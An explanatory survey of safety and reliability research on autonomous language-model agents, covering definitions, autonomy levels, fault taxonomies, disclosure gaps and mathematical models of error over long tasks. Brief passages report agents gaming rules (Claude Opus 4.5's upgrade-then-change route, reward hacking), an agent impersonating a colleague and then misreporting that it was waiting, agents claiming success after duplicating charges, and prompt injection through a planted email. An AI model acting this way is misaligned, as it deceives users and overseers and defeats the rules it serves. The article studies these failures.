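# Safety and reliability research on autonomous AI agents

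## What autonomous AI agents are and the ways they fail

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result, with little or no human approval of each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Businesses use agents mainly to write software and answer customers. Safety and reliability researchers study whether agents do what people meant, how often and how badly they fail, how an early mistake affects the rest of a task, and how well people or other programs can check the work.

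There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares those of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition is based on the result and Anthropic's on who controls the steps, so a fixed script containing a language model could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time. An agent that learns nothing from one task to the next still meets the definition above, because it has the loop of action and result.

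### The loop, in one rebooking

Suppose a passenger with a relative in hospital asks an airline to move her flight home from Tuesday to Thursday for at most $200 more. Researchers test agents on requests like this. In *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent works with a booking database and a set of airline rules. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), keeps the main rules of conduct nearly word for word.

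The model only reads and writes text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that builds the model's input, runs its tools, keeps its records and decides when it stops. The tools are functions such as "look up a reservation" or "charge a card". Memory is whatever the harness carries forward, from the conversation so far to notes saved for later use. The environment is everything the tools can reach, including the airline's database, the payment service and the passenger.

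On the first pass, the harness joins the airline's rules, the passenger's message and a list of tools into one long input. The model outputs a request to look up her reservation. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the input, and the model then requests Thursday's flights. A few passes later, the model offers the passenger a flight at a given price, she accepts, and the model calls the tool that changes the booking. The full record of these actions and results is called the run's trajectory.

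*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), divides the loop into five stages: perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn. It does not require every agent to have this design. The stages are useful mainly for locating a mistake, since an agent that misreads a departure date needs a different fix from one that reads it correctly but plans a forbidden change.

### Degrees of autonomy

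Engineers ranked machines by autonomy long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the habit to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment, and from there to the levels of driving automation that the car industry uses. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels and name each after the part that remains for the user. In the rebooking they would look roughly like this:

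- Operator: the passenger does the rebooking herself, and the agent suggests flights when she asks.
- Collaborator: they divide the work, and she can take over any part of it at any moment.
- Consultant: the agent plans and carries out the change, but asks which departure time she prefers.
- Approver: the agent picks the flight and comes back to her only for a login, a payment or some other step that it cannot settle alone.
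- Observer: the agent rebooks without asking. She can read its log and switch it off, and that is all.

An agent under the τ-bench rules is close to the approver level, because it must list the details of any database change and get an explicit yes before making it.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that calls a calculator all day in the background, and has no other tools, has high autonomy but low agency. An agent with many tools has more agency, but less autonomy if it must keep asking for feedback.

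Feng and colleagues acknowledge that if the user approves whatever appears on the screen, an approver-level agent works in practice like an observer-level agent. They describe an agent that could generate revenue after one simple approval, and judge its risk similar to that of an agent that needs no approval. The user's actual control therefore depends on how she uses the agent, and the level describes only its design.

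### What the agent should do

Before anyone can call a run a failure, they need a statement of what the agent should have done. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write such a specification in four parts, S = (G, I, A, B). For the passenger they might read:

- G, the outcome: she holds a confirmed seat on a Thursday flight.
- I, the conditions that must hold: her name, her baggage and every other customer's booking stay as they were.
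- A, the permitted actions: searching and reading at any time, and changing the booking only after she has said yes.
- B, the budget: $200 of her money, plus limits on steps, time and computing cost.

A run completes the task if G is true at the end. It does so within the rules only if every action belonged to A and the conditions in I held. An agent that moves her to Thursday for $180 without asking has completed the task but broken the rules. A tester who looks only at the final booking record cannot tell that agent from one that asked first.

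An agent can stop safely without making G true. If every Thursday flight costs more than $200, and the agent tells her so and leaves Tuesday's booking alone, then G is false but the agent has still behaved correctly. This holds only because the specification allows the agent to give up or hand the case to a person. An agent that releases the Tuesday seat and then stops without telling her has not stopped safely.

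### Faults, errors and failures

Agent researchers borrow terms for describing failures from an older field, dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three words that people often mix up. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

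Suppose an agent is booking a flight for a passenger in Los Angeles, and the airline's search tool lists departure times in Universal Time without labeling them. The unlabeled times are a fault. The agent finds a flight listed at 01:30 on Thursday and notes it as a Thursday flight, although it leaves at 17:30 on Wednesday in Los Angeles. The false note is an error. If the agent books the seat, the passenger has a ticket for the wrong day, which is a failure. If the agent happens to read the local time before booking and corrects the note, the error disappears and no failure follows. For a noon departure, the same fault would lie dormant because the date is the same in both time zones.

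Definitions of failure differ in a way that matters for agents. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, not its written specification. By this definition, a system can follow its specification exactly and still fail because of a fault in the specification. Wang and colleagues define a failure as a violation of the specification, which is easier to test but misses that case.

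### Three problems in one booking

The airline rules in *τ²-Bench* forbid flight changes on basic economy tickets, but they let any passenger change cabin, and they let passengers in other cabins change flights. An agent can therefore upgrade a basic economy passenger and then change her flight. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did this, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. The test counted it as a failure because the answer key listed refusal as the correct response. Anthropic called the route legitimate, but added that elsewhere a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's safety documentation, which reports that the model stopped doing this when the policy explicitly stated that it was intended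 to prevent any path to a modification.

This problem of specification makes agents hard to grade as well as hard to instruct. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks depended on rules with more than one defensible reading. Three models succeeded in 37% of their runs on those tasks and 51% on the rest, and GPT-5, which did best of the three on the other tasks, had the largest drop. Seven tasks is a small sample, but Cao also found an inconsistency that doesn't depend on sample size. A later revision of the test, τ³-bench, permits the upgrade-then-change route in one task and forbids it in another under the same clause.

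If nobody catches the wrong date, it spreads to later steps, which is called error propagation. The agent copies the date from its notes into the booking, then into a message that extends the passenger's hotel stay until Thursday, and then into her calendar, although her flight leaves on Wednesday afternoon. The records now agree on the wrong date, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and only checking the airline's timetable again would.

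Oversight can fail even when an agent asks for approval as the rules require. For example, a booking agent lists the flight, the fare and the word "Thursday", which it copied from its own false note, and asks the passenger to confirm. The details match what she wanted, so she agrees, but she has checked only the agent's description of the flight. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve without reading, but here even a careful reader would approve.

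### Reliability, robustness, safety and security

Avižienis and colleagues use "dependability" as the broad term for service that people can justifiably trust, and treat reliability and safety as two of its attributes. Wang and colleagues point out that papers on agents often use "reliability" to mean dependability as a whole. This usage hides some differences worth keeping.

Reliability is how dependably an agent performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, while safety concerns how much harm its failures do. An agent that handles 999 rebookings correctly but cancels a family's seats on a sold-out flight on the thousandth is reliable by most standards, but it isn't safe. If an agent instead hands half its customers to human staff and harms none of them, it is safe but unreliable. The two goals can conflict because stopping protects the customer but leaves the work undone.

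Robustness is the degree to which an agent's performance holds when its inputs, tools or surroundings change. An agent that succeeds in 60% of runs, whether the booking system is healthy or keeps timing out, is robust but unreliable. An agent can also succeed every time under fixed conditions without being robust, for example if it fails when the airline renames a field in its database.

Security is about preventing unauthorised access and control. An agent that keeps card numbers private and refuses every instruction from strangers is secure, but it is unreliable if it books the wrong day. Another agent may cope with every outage but obey an instruction that someone has hidden in a hotel's confirmation email, an attack called prompt injection. Avižienis and colleagues would also count this attack as an external fault, specifically a malicious one, so the border between security and robustness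 depends partly on whether anyone intended harm.

### How agents differ from chatbots and ordinary software

If a chatbot misreads a flight timetable, the passenger can still check its answer before she buys a ticket, but an agent that makes the same mistake can buy the ticket itself. Similarly, Qi and colleagues note that an attacker's planted instruction can make a chatbot write something misleading, but can make a tool-using agent run unauthorised code or send out private data.

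The contrast with ordinary software is less obvious, and retries show it best. Suppose the agent sends the charge for the fare difference and the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, or it may still be on its way. In either case, the agent sees a timeout and, if it checks, no charge. To be sure of finishing the job, it must eventually send the charge again, and if the original was merely slow, the passenger pays twice. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no amount of checking first removes this risk unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit.

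Programmers solved the problem years ago with idempotency keys, unique labels that let a service carry out each labelled request only once. This works only if the retry carries the same label as the original. Conventional software resends a stored request, but an agent's model writes the request again and may change it. Li ran 25,930 simulated episodes with deliberate faults. Leading models instructed to act exactly once duplicated a slow request in 56% of episodes. Letting every request carry a key cut duplicates from 28% to 4% overall. In every remaining case, the agent had either left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry, which is direct evidence that an agent's retry does not always repeat the original request. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something. These percentages describe what follows a fault in a simulation, not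 how often real connections time out.

Stored records can also be false even when they are intact. Ordinary software can confirm that nobody has altered or corrupted a record, and that check is largely sufficient for a bank balance. But an agent's memory also holds statements such as "fare rules verified". The harness may preserve that statement perfectly even though the agent never verified anything, or even though an earlier note said "not checked" and a summary changed it. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a record needs its source attached, because whether it is true depends on where it came from.

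An agent's actions can also affect systems that it does not control. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was located. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier step would not change the account's name back. In the passenger's case, the Tuesday seat may already belong to another customer, and a refund for a double charge comes after the money has left her account.

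### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study these failures in seven main ways, and each suits a different question about the rebooking agent.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | If each step succeeds with a given probability, how likely is a clean run of thirty steps? | Whether real steps fail in the way the model assumes |
| Repeated tests | Does the same request succeed ten times out of ten, and does it still succeed when a tool times out? | How the agent does on requests unlike those in the test |
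| Controlled tests of conduct | Does the agent keep to the rules when breaking them would please the customer, or when a planted email tells it to? | Whether it would act the same way outside a test |
| Readings of failed runs | At which step did the wrong date enter, and what carried it into the booking? | How common such runs are among all runs |
| Experiments on oversight and remedies | Does an approval screen, a second model or a compulsory key stop the mistake? | Whether the benefit survives busy staff and unfamiliar faults |
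| Observation of real use | How much do people let agents do unattended, and when do they step in? | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Incident reports | What has gone wrong outside the laboratory, and with what damage? | How often it happens, since nobody knows the total number of runs |

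## How research on agent safety grew as agents became a main goal of AI

Long before language models could act as agents, researchers studied agents that follow an order but do damage in the process. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the hypothetical example of a program that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up to tape. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and the paper examines how a real program could follow such a law.

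### Safety rules for planning programs

Weld and Etzioni worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. They proposed two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule names a condition C that the agent must never newly break. Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ the state after the agent's j-th action. A plan satisfies the rule if, for every step j and every object that C could describe:

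if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

If a dont-disturb rule requires each file either to exist or to have a copy on tape, the agent may delete only files with copies. A restore rule is weaker. Its condition may become false while the agent works but must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself rules that out. For example, an agent may decompress old mail to search it if it compresses the files again afterwards. Dont-disturb rules override the user's order, which overrides restore rules.

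The planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. If an action would delete paper.tex, which has no tape copy, the planner can plan to copy the file first, or reject the deletion and look for space elsewhere. The check is fast because it only compares the action's effects with the rules.

Weld and Etzioni's approach also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. None of these assumptions holds for an agent that rebooks flights while other customers take seats and connections time out. Someone must also think of each rule in advance. Weld and Etzioni offered their rules as an illustration, and called for "some credible and computationally tractable means" of making agents safe before anyone released them.

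Other researchers tried to prove that agents would behave as intended, mainly through model checking, in which a program explores the states a system can reach and reports any that violate a stated property. In *Verifying Multi-agent Programs by Model Checking* (2006), Bordini and colleagues translated agents written as explicit beliefs and plans into a form that existing model checkers could search. When Bakar and Selamat reviewed 231 studies of agent verification in 2018, model checking was the most common technique. It works best when the agent's rules are written down, and a language model has no such rules to search.

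### Agents that learn

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, had already moved much of an agent's behavior out of written rules. Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five problems that follow, using a cleaning robot as their example:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
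- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: its owner can't check every decision, so it must learn from occasional feedback which objects are rubbish.
- Safe exploration: it may try new ways of mopping, but not with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

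Weld and Etzioni had already written about side effects, but *Concrete Problems* added a list of problems that machine learning researchers could run experiments on. The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that yearly publications on AI safety had grown since 2016, the year *Concrete Problems* appeared, with a large share on safe reinforcement learning. The review attributes part of the growth to the spread of deep learning, so the timing is weak evidence that *Concrete Problems* caused it.

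Leike and colleagues turned several of these problems into tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents eight small grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a longer route leaves it movable. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal quickly, but a second score, hidden from the agent, penalizes trapping the box. Neither of the two learning algorithms they tried solved the eight worlds satisfactorily. Later tests also separated the score an agent sees from the score its designers care about.

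In 2018 Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification concerns the gaps between what people want, what they write down and what the system does. Robustness here includes resistance to attacks. Assurance covers monitoring the system and stepping in while it runs. Lisanne Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that automation can make this job harder for people. The division gave monitoring and control equal standing with training a better agent.

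### Language models start to act

In late 2022 Yao and colleagues described ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searches. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, ran a model in a loop with a goal and some tools, and anyone could try it. In June OpenAI added function calling, a standard way for developers to let its models request tools. Developers no longer had to train an agent for each job and could build one by writing instructions in English.

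Chan and colleagues had posted *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that February. They named four properties that make a system more agentic: people give it a goal without specifying how to reach it, it affects the world without a person in between, it acts as if pursuing an objective, and it plans over long periods. They argued that these properties can cause delayed and widespread harms, and insisted that the people who build and deploy such systems remain responsible.

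OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit and colleagues, December 2023) divided responsibility for AI agents among the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent and the user. It proposed seven practices, including checking that an agent suits the task, requiring approval for some actions, monitoring the agent automatically, and keeping the ability to switch it off. It also listed unsolved problems with each practice, such as how a person could review a long series of actions quickly enough. OpenAI announced research grants of $10,000 to $100,000 alongside the paper.

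Companies then developed protocols for connecting agents. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) trace the main steps in their survey *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data, in November 2024, and Google released a protocol for agents to communicate with each other in April 2025.

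Public bodies took up agent safety later. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers shared protocols and agents' security and identity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warned that unreliability is more dangerous in agents because people have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm.

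### What developers disclose

The AI Agent Index began as a public database of deployed agents. Its makers collected data for the first edition, which covered 67 agents, between August 2024 and January 2025, according to the index's *Further Details*. The second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used or commercially important general-purpose agents and records 45 kinds of information about each. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents.

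Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. The share of missing entries was highest for business platforms, at 66%, and lowest for chat products, at 44%. Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while the products of Manus and Moonshot AI had it in one. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information on testing by outsiders.

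Only four agents had their own system card (a developer's report on a product's risks and tests): ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the others run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a report on the model alone leaves out the tools, memory and permissions that a second company adds. That company usually can't inspect the model, and the model's developer can't foresee every use. Perplexity's browser agent Comet was among the most autonomous agents in the Index, yet Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it.

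The Index also describes a gap between reports of capability and reports of safety. But developers seem to have published little about either, with capability scores for only nine agents and internal safety results for five. A blank entry doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. The Index therefore measures what a buyer or regulator could find out at the end of 2025, and it excludes agents that companies use only internally.

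### Counting the growth

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how safety research treats racial harm, provides the broadest count of safety papers. It used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The total number of papers roughly tripled over the same period, so larger conferences alone do not explain the increase.

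This count covers AI safety as a whole, and defines it narrowly. Silva put robustness work on deployed models in a separate class, which probably excludes much research on agent reliability. The only categories about agents are the theory of agents, with 37 papers, and multi-agent safety, with 19 papers in six years. A paper on an agent that obeys instructions in a planted email could be classed under attacks or safeguards instead, so the 19 papers aren't a full count of agent safety research.

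The most useful data on the growth of agent safety research tracks benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) searched four databases, followed citations and read conference proceedings. They found 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Two date from 2023, and the sharpest growth came in 2025. They applied the same inclusion rules throughout, which makes the trend more credible than most. But the rules exclude tests that measure only whether an agent finishes its task, so the count misses part of the work on reliability. Of the ten kinds of risk they mapped, robustness and reliability had the least coverage.

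By contrast, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 general AI safety benchmarks, found that releases accelerated through 2023 and slowed in 2024 and 2025. Researchers may have moved from testing chatbots to testing agents, but comparing the two catalogues can't establish that because they use different rules.

Other counts reflect how papers were selected more than how the field grew. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes 31 papers from 2025 and 22 from the first four months of 2026, and describes the growth as exponential. It required at least 20 citations for most preprints from before 2025 but none for later ones, so its counts could rise even if the field did not grow.

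The review *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) excluded everything before 2022, so it omits the work of the planning era. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gathered 683 papers, 577 of them dated 2023 or later, and warns that its totals do not estimate the size of the field. Keyword searches, by contrast, include too many unrelated papers. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) started from about 995 papers and dropped 941 because they concerned autonomous devices or other kinds of AI.

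Agent research overall has grown very fast. Petrova and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for "agentic AI" and found the phrase in 273 of every 100,000 computer science works in 2025 and 807 in the first five months of 2026. An earlier wave of agent research, measured by the phrase "semantic web service", peaked at 143 in 2008. Part of the recent rise comes from a change in vocabulary, because few people used "agentic AI" before late 2023. Using Google Scholar, Staufer and colleagues found more than twice as many papers mentioning "AI agent" or "agentic AI" from 2025 as from the previous five years combined.

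AI research in general grew more slowly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 2,445 accepted papers at five large conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, an eightfold rise.

These figures don't show whether safety's share of agent research rose or fell. Measuring the change would require a fixed set of venues, the same definition of an agent safety paper for every year, and labels checked by hand. Silva's method could measure it if a category for agents were added. There is also no reliable count of workshops or funding calls on agent safety, and single announcements such as OpenAI's grants can't replace one.

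### Whether safety work followed deployment

Researchers were working on these safety problems before agents such as AutoGPT and Operator were released. Weld and Etzioni described the file-deleting agent in 1994. *Concrete Problems* named reward hacking as a research problem seven years before AutoGPT appeared, and Chan and colleagues published their warning about a month before it. Shavit and colleagues proposed approval steps and off switches in December 2023, before OpenAI released Operator, its first agent for using websites, in January 2025.

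The case that tests and standards were ahead of agent development is weaker. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 24 were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025, and agent safety benchmarks grew fastest in 2025. By the end of that year, 20 of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, and NIST's initiative had not yet begun. In early 2026, security failures in the open-source agent OpenClaw drew further attention to agent safety.

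Some of this delay was unavoidable, because nobody could measure how a language model handles a booking system before agents built on language models existed. Developers may also have run tests before release that they never published. But companies did not wait for the credible means of safety that Weld and Etzioni had asked for, and without which the two had predicted society would reject autonomous agents. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents, though Staufer and colleagues cite the survey with a warning about hype.

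## Mathematical models of how errors add up over long tasks

The simplest mathematical model of a long task multiplies together the success rates of its steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the task needs N steps in a row, its chance of a run without errors is

p^N.

An agent with 99% accuracy per step gets through a 30-step rebooking without an error 74% of the time. At 69 steps its chance falls below one half, and at 100 steps it is 37%. Solving for N gives the length of task that the agent completes with some chosen probability s:

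N = ln s / ln p.

When errors are rare, the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success drops to one half is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate. That number is 69 for an agent that errs once in 100 steps and 693 for one that errs once in 1,000. Finishing 1,000 steps 99% of the time requires a much lower error rate, about one error in 100,000 steps.

### What the formula leaves out

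The formula p^N assumes that every step is equally hard, that an error on one step doesn't change the odds of an error on another, and that no error can be undone. Real tasks depart from these assumptions. Some departures raise the chance of success above p^N, and others lower it.

For a given average accuracy per step, a run is less likely to succeed if some steps are less reliable than others. Suppose 29 of the 30 steps in the rebooking are certain to succeed, and the remaining one, reading the fare rules, succeeds 70% of the time. The average accuracy is still 99%, but the whole run succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 74% if every step were 99% accurate.

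Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are so easy that it never errs, and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step. The average error rate at the first step is 1%, as before, but the agent now finishes 62% of its 69-step tasks instead of 50%.

Statisticians who study how long patients or machines survive handle changing odds with a hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If λⱼ is the hazard at step j, the chance of getting through N steps is

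S(N) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N),

and in continuous time it is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du).

A constant hazard gives p^N again. The hazard would rise during a task if the agent's notes filled up with false statements, and fall if the hardest part, such as working out what the passenger wants, came at the start.

### Errors that the agent can repair

A small extension allows for repair. At each step, let a correct run pick up an error with probability e, and let a run that contains an error find and fix it with probability r. If A_N is the chance that the run is correct after N steps, then

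A_{N+1} = (1 − e)A_N + r(1 − A_N),

and for a run that starts out correct the solution is

A_N = r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)](1 − e − r)^N.

When r = 0, this reduces to p^N. With an error rate of 1% and a repair rate of 10%, the chance of being correct levels off at 91% as the task gets longer. Even a weak ability to repair errors therefore keeps the chance of success from shrinking toward zero.

Some errors cannot be repaired. For example, the passenger's Tuesday seat may already belong to someone else. Suppose one error in ten is permanent, so each step has a 0.1% risk of a permanent error and a 0.9% risk of a repairable one. The agent's chance of success then falls below one half at about 607 steps, compared with 69 steps without repair at the same total error rate. Over a long task, errors that nobody can fix or notice matter much more than the total number of errors. The extension is still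 too favorable to the agent in one respect, because it gives an old error the same chance of repair as a new one. In practice, a wrong date is easier to fix in the agent's notes than after the agent has copied it into a hotel booking.

### METR's time horizon

Steps are hard to count in real work because one agent may do in two tool calls what another does in twenty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. They defined an agent's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the agent completes half of the time.

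The original 170 tasks covered software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. Written in terms of the time t itself, the curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

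where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls around it. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was close to that, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15.

The horizon is the amount of human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. People often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone, but METR (2026) rejects that reading in a January note on the measure's limitations. When agents succeed, they are usually much faster than people.

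### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results needed only a constant hazard per minute of human working time. The success curve is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

and the 50% horizon h becomes a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. His rationale was that a long task is a chain of subtasks and the agent must succeed at every one. With a constant hazard it makes no difference whether someone divides an hour's work into six parts or sixty. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that has a 50% chance of doing Monday's work correctly has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

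The task length for any success rate s follows directly:

t = h × log₂(1/s).

An agent with a two-hour half-life succeeds half of the time on tasks that take a person two hours. By this formula, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 120 × 0.322 = 38.6 minutes, and reaches 99% only on tasks of 120 × 0.0145 = 1.74 minutes or less.

Ord found that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. His curve predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, a difference he considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

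People seemed to do better. They succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would leave them with 6% success at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%. This may be because people repair their mistakes. But the human data also pooled people of different ability, which produces a slower decline even if each person's hazard is constant. Ord pointed out in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also slow the decline in the agents' curves, and this became the central issue in the later dispute.

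### Whether the hazard falls during a task

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1), rises (k > 1) or falls (k < 1) over time. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. The following month, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He did so because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

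The choice of curve has large consequences for high reliability. The table works out three curves for agents with the same two-hour horizon.

| Curve | Task length for 80% success | Task length for 99% success | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 30 minutes | 73 seconds | 20% |

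Hamilton found that METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but in his fits the Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Ord thought the Weibull slightly more plausible in advance, but called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". That seems right, and perhaps too mild, because with the human value of k, the Weibull implies that a two-hour 50% horizon comes with a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second, which is hard to believe of people.

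Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that the curves could not support the conclusion about falling hazards, because METR's data contain each task at only one length. Such a curve can fall because the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, or because it fails the hard tasks early and the easy ones remain.

The earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to produce the effect, even though the hazard on each task stays constant. The average hazard is 1% at the first step. By the hundredth step, most runs on hard tasks have failed, so 88% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks and the average hazard has fallen to 0.23%.

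METR's own curve can come from such a mixture. Give every task a constant hazard λ, and let λ vary from task to task according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging over the tasks gives

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · h e^(−λh) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h),

which is the log-logistic curve with β = 1.

Zhao's result is more general. Suppose each task has its own difficulty Z, and the hazard accumulated by time t is Z(t/s)^k, so that k now describes a single task. With a suitable spread of difficulty, any k at or above β can produce the same log-logistic curve. If β is less than 1, the hazard within tasks could therefore be falling, constant or rising. The shape of a fitted Weibull curve is likewise only a lower limit on k. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and mixed difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, close to the values that had changed Ord's mind.

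This removes the reason for rejecting a constant hazard, but it doesn't support one, because a rising hazard fits the curve equally well.

### What repeated runs add

Running each task twice shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for an agent, which a curve of success rate against task length does not show. Suppose an agent has a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks. If every run is a coin toss, both runs of a task succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs succeed 50% of the time.

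In Zhao's model the chance that both runs succeed, one case of the measure called pass^k, is the original curve evaluated at a longer time:

S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) t).

The k in this exponent is the shape parameter of the hazard and is unrelated to the k in pass^k. For a log-logistic curve with β = 1, an agent at its 50% horizon succeeds on both of two attempts at the same task 33% of the time if the hazard is constant, and 41% of the time if k = 2. More agreement between attempts points to a steeper hazard within tasks, because it reflects larger differences between tasks, and a steeper hazard is needed to keep those differences from flattening the overall curve.

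The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. The result shows how the hazard changes within a task only if the first 30 minutes of an eight-hour task are as hard for the agent as a 30-minute task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. This assumption fails if the eight-hour task begins with a larger codebase or longer instructions, as it may well do.

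Records of success or failure at the end of each task usually can't show whether agents fail as often early in a long task as they do in a short one. As long as success falls with length, researchers can draw a single survival curve through the results and treat every short task as the opening of a longer one, whatever happened early in the long tasks. Testing that assumption requires a check at a fixed point partway through tasks that begin the same way.

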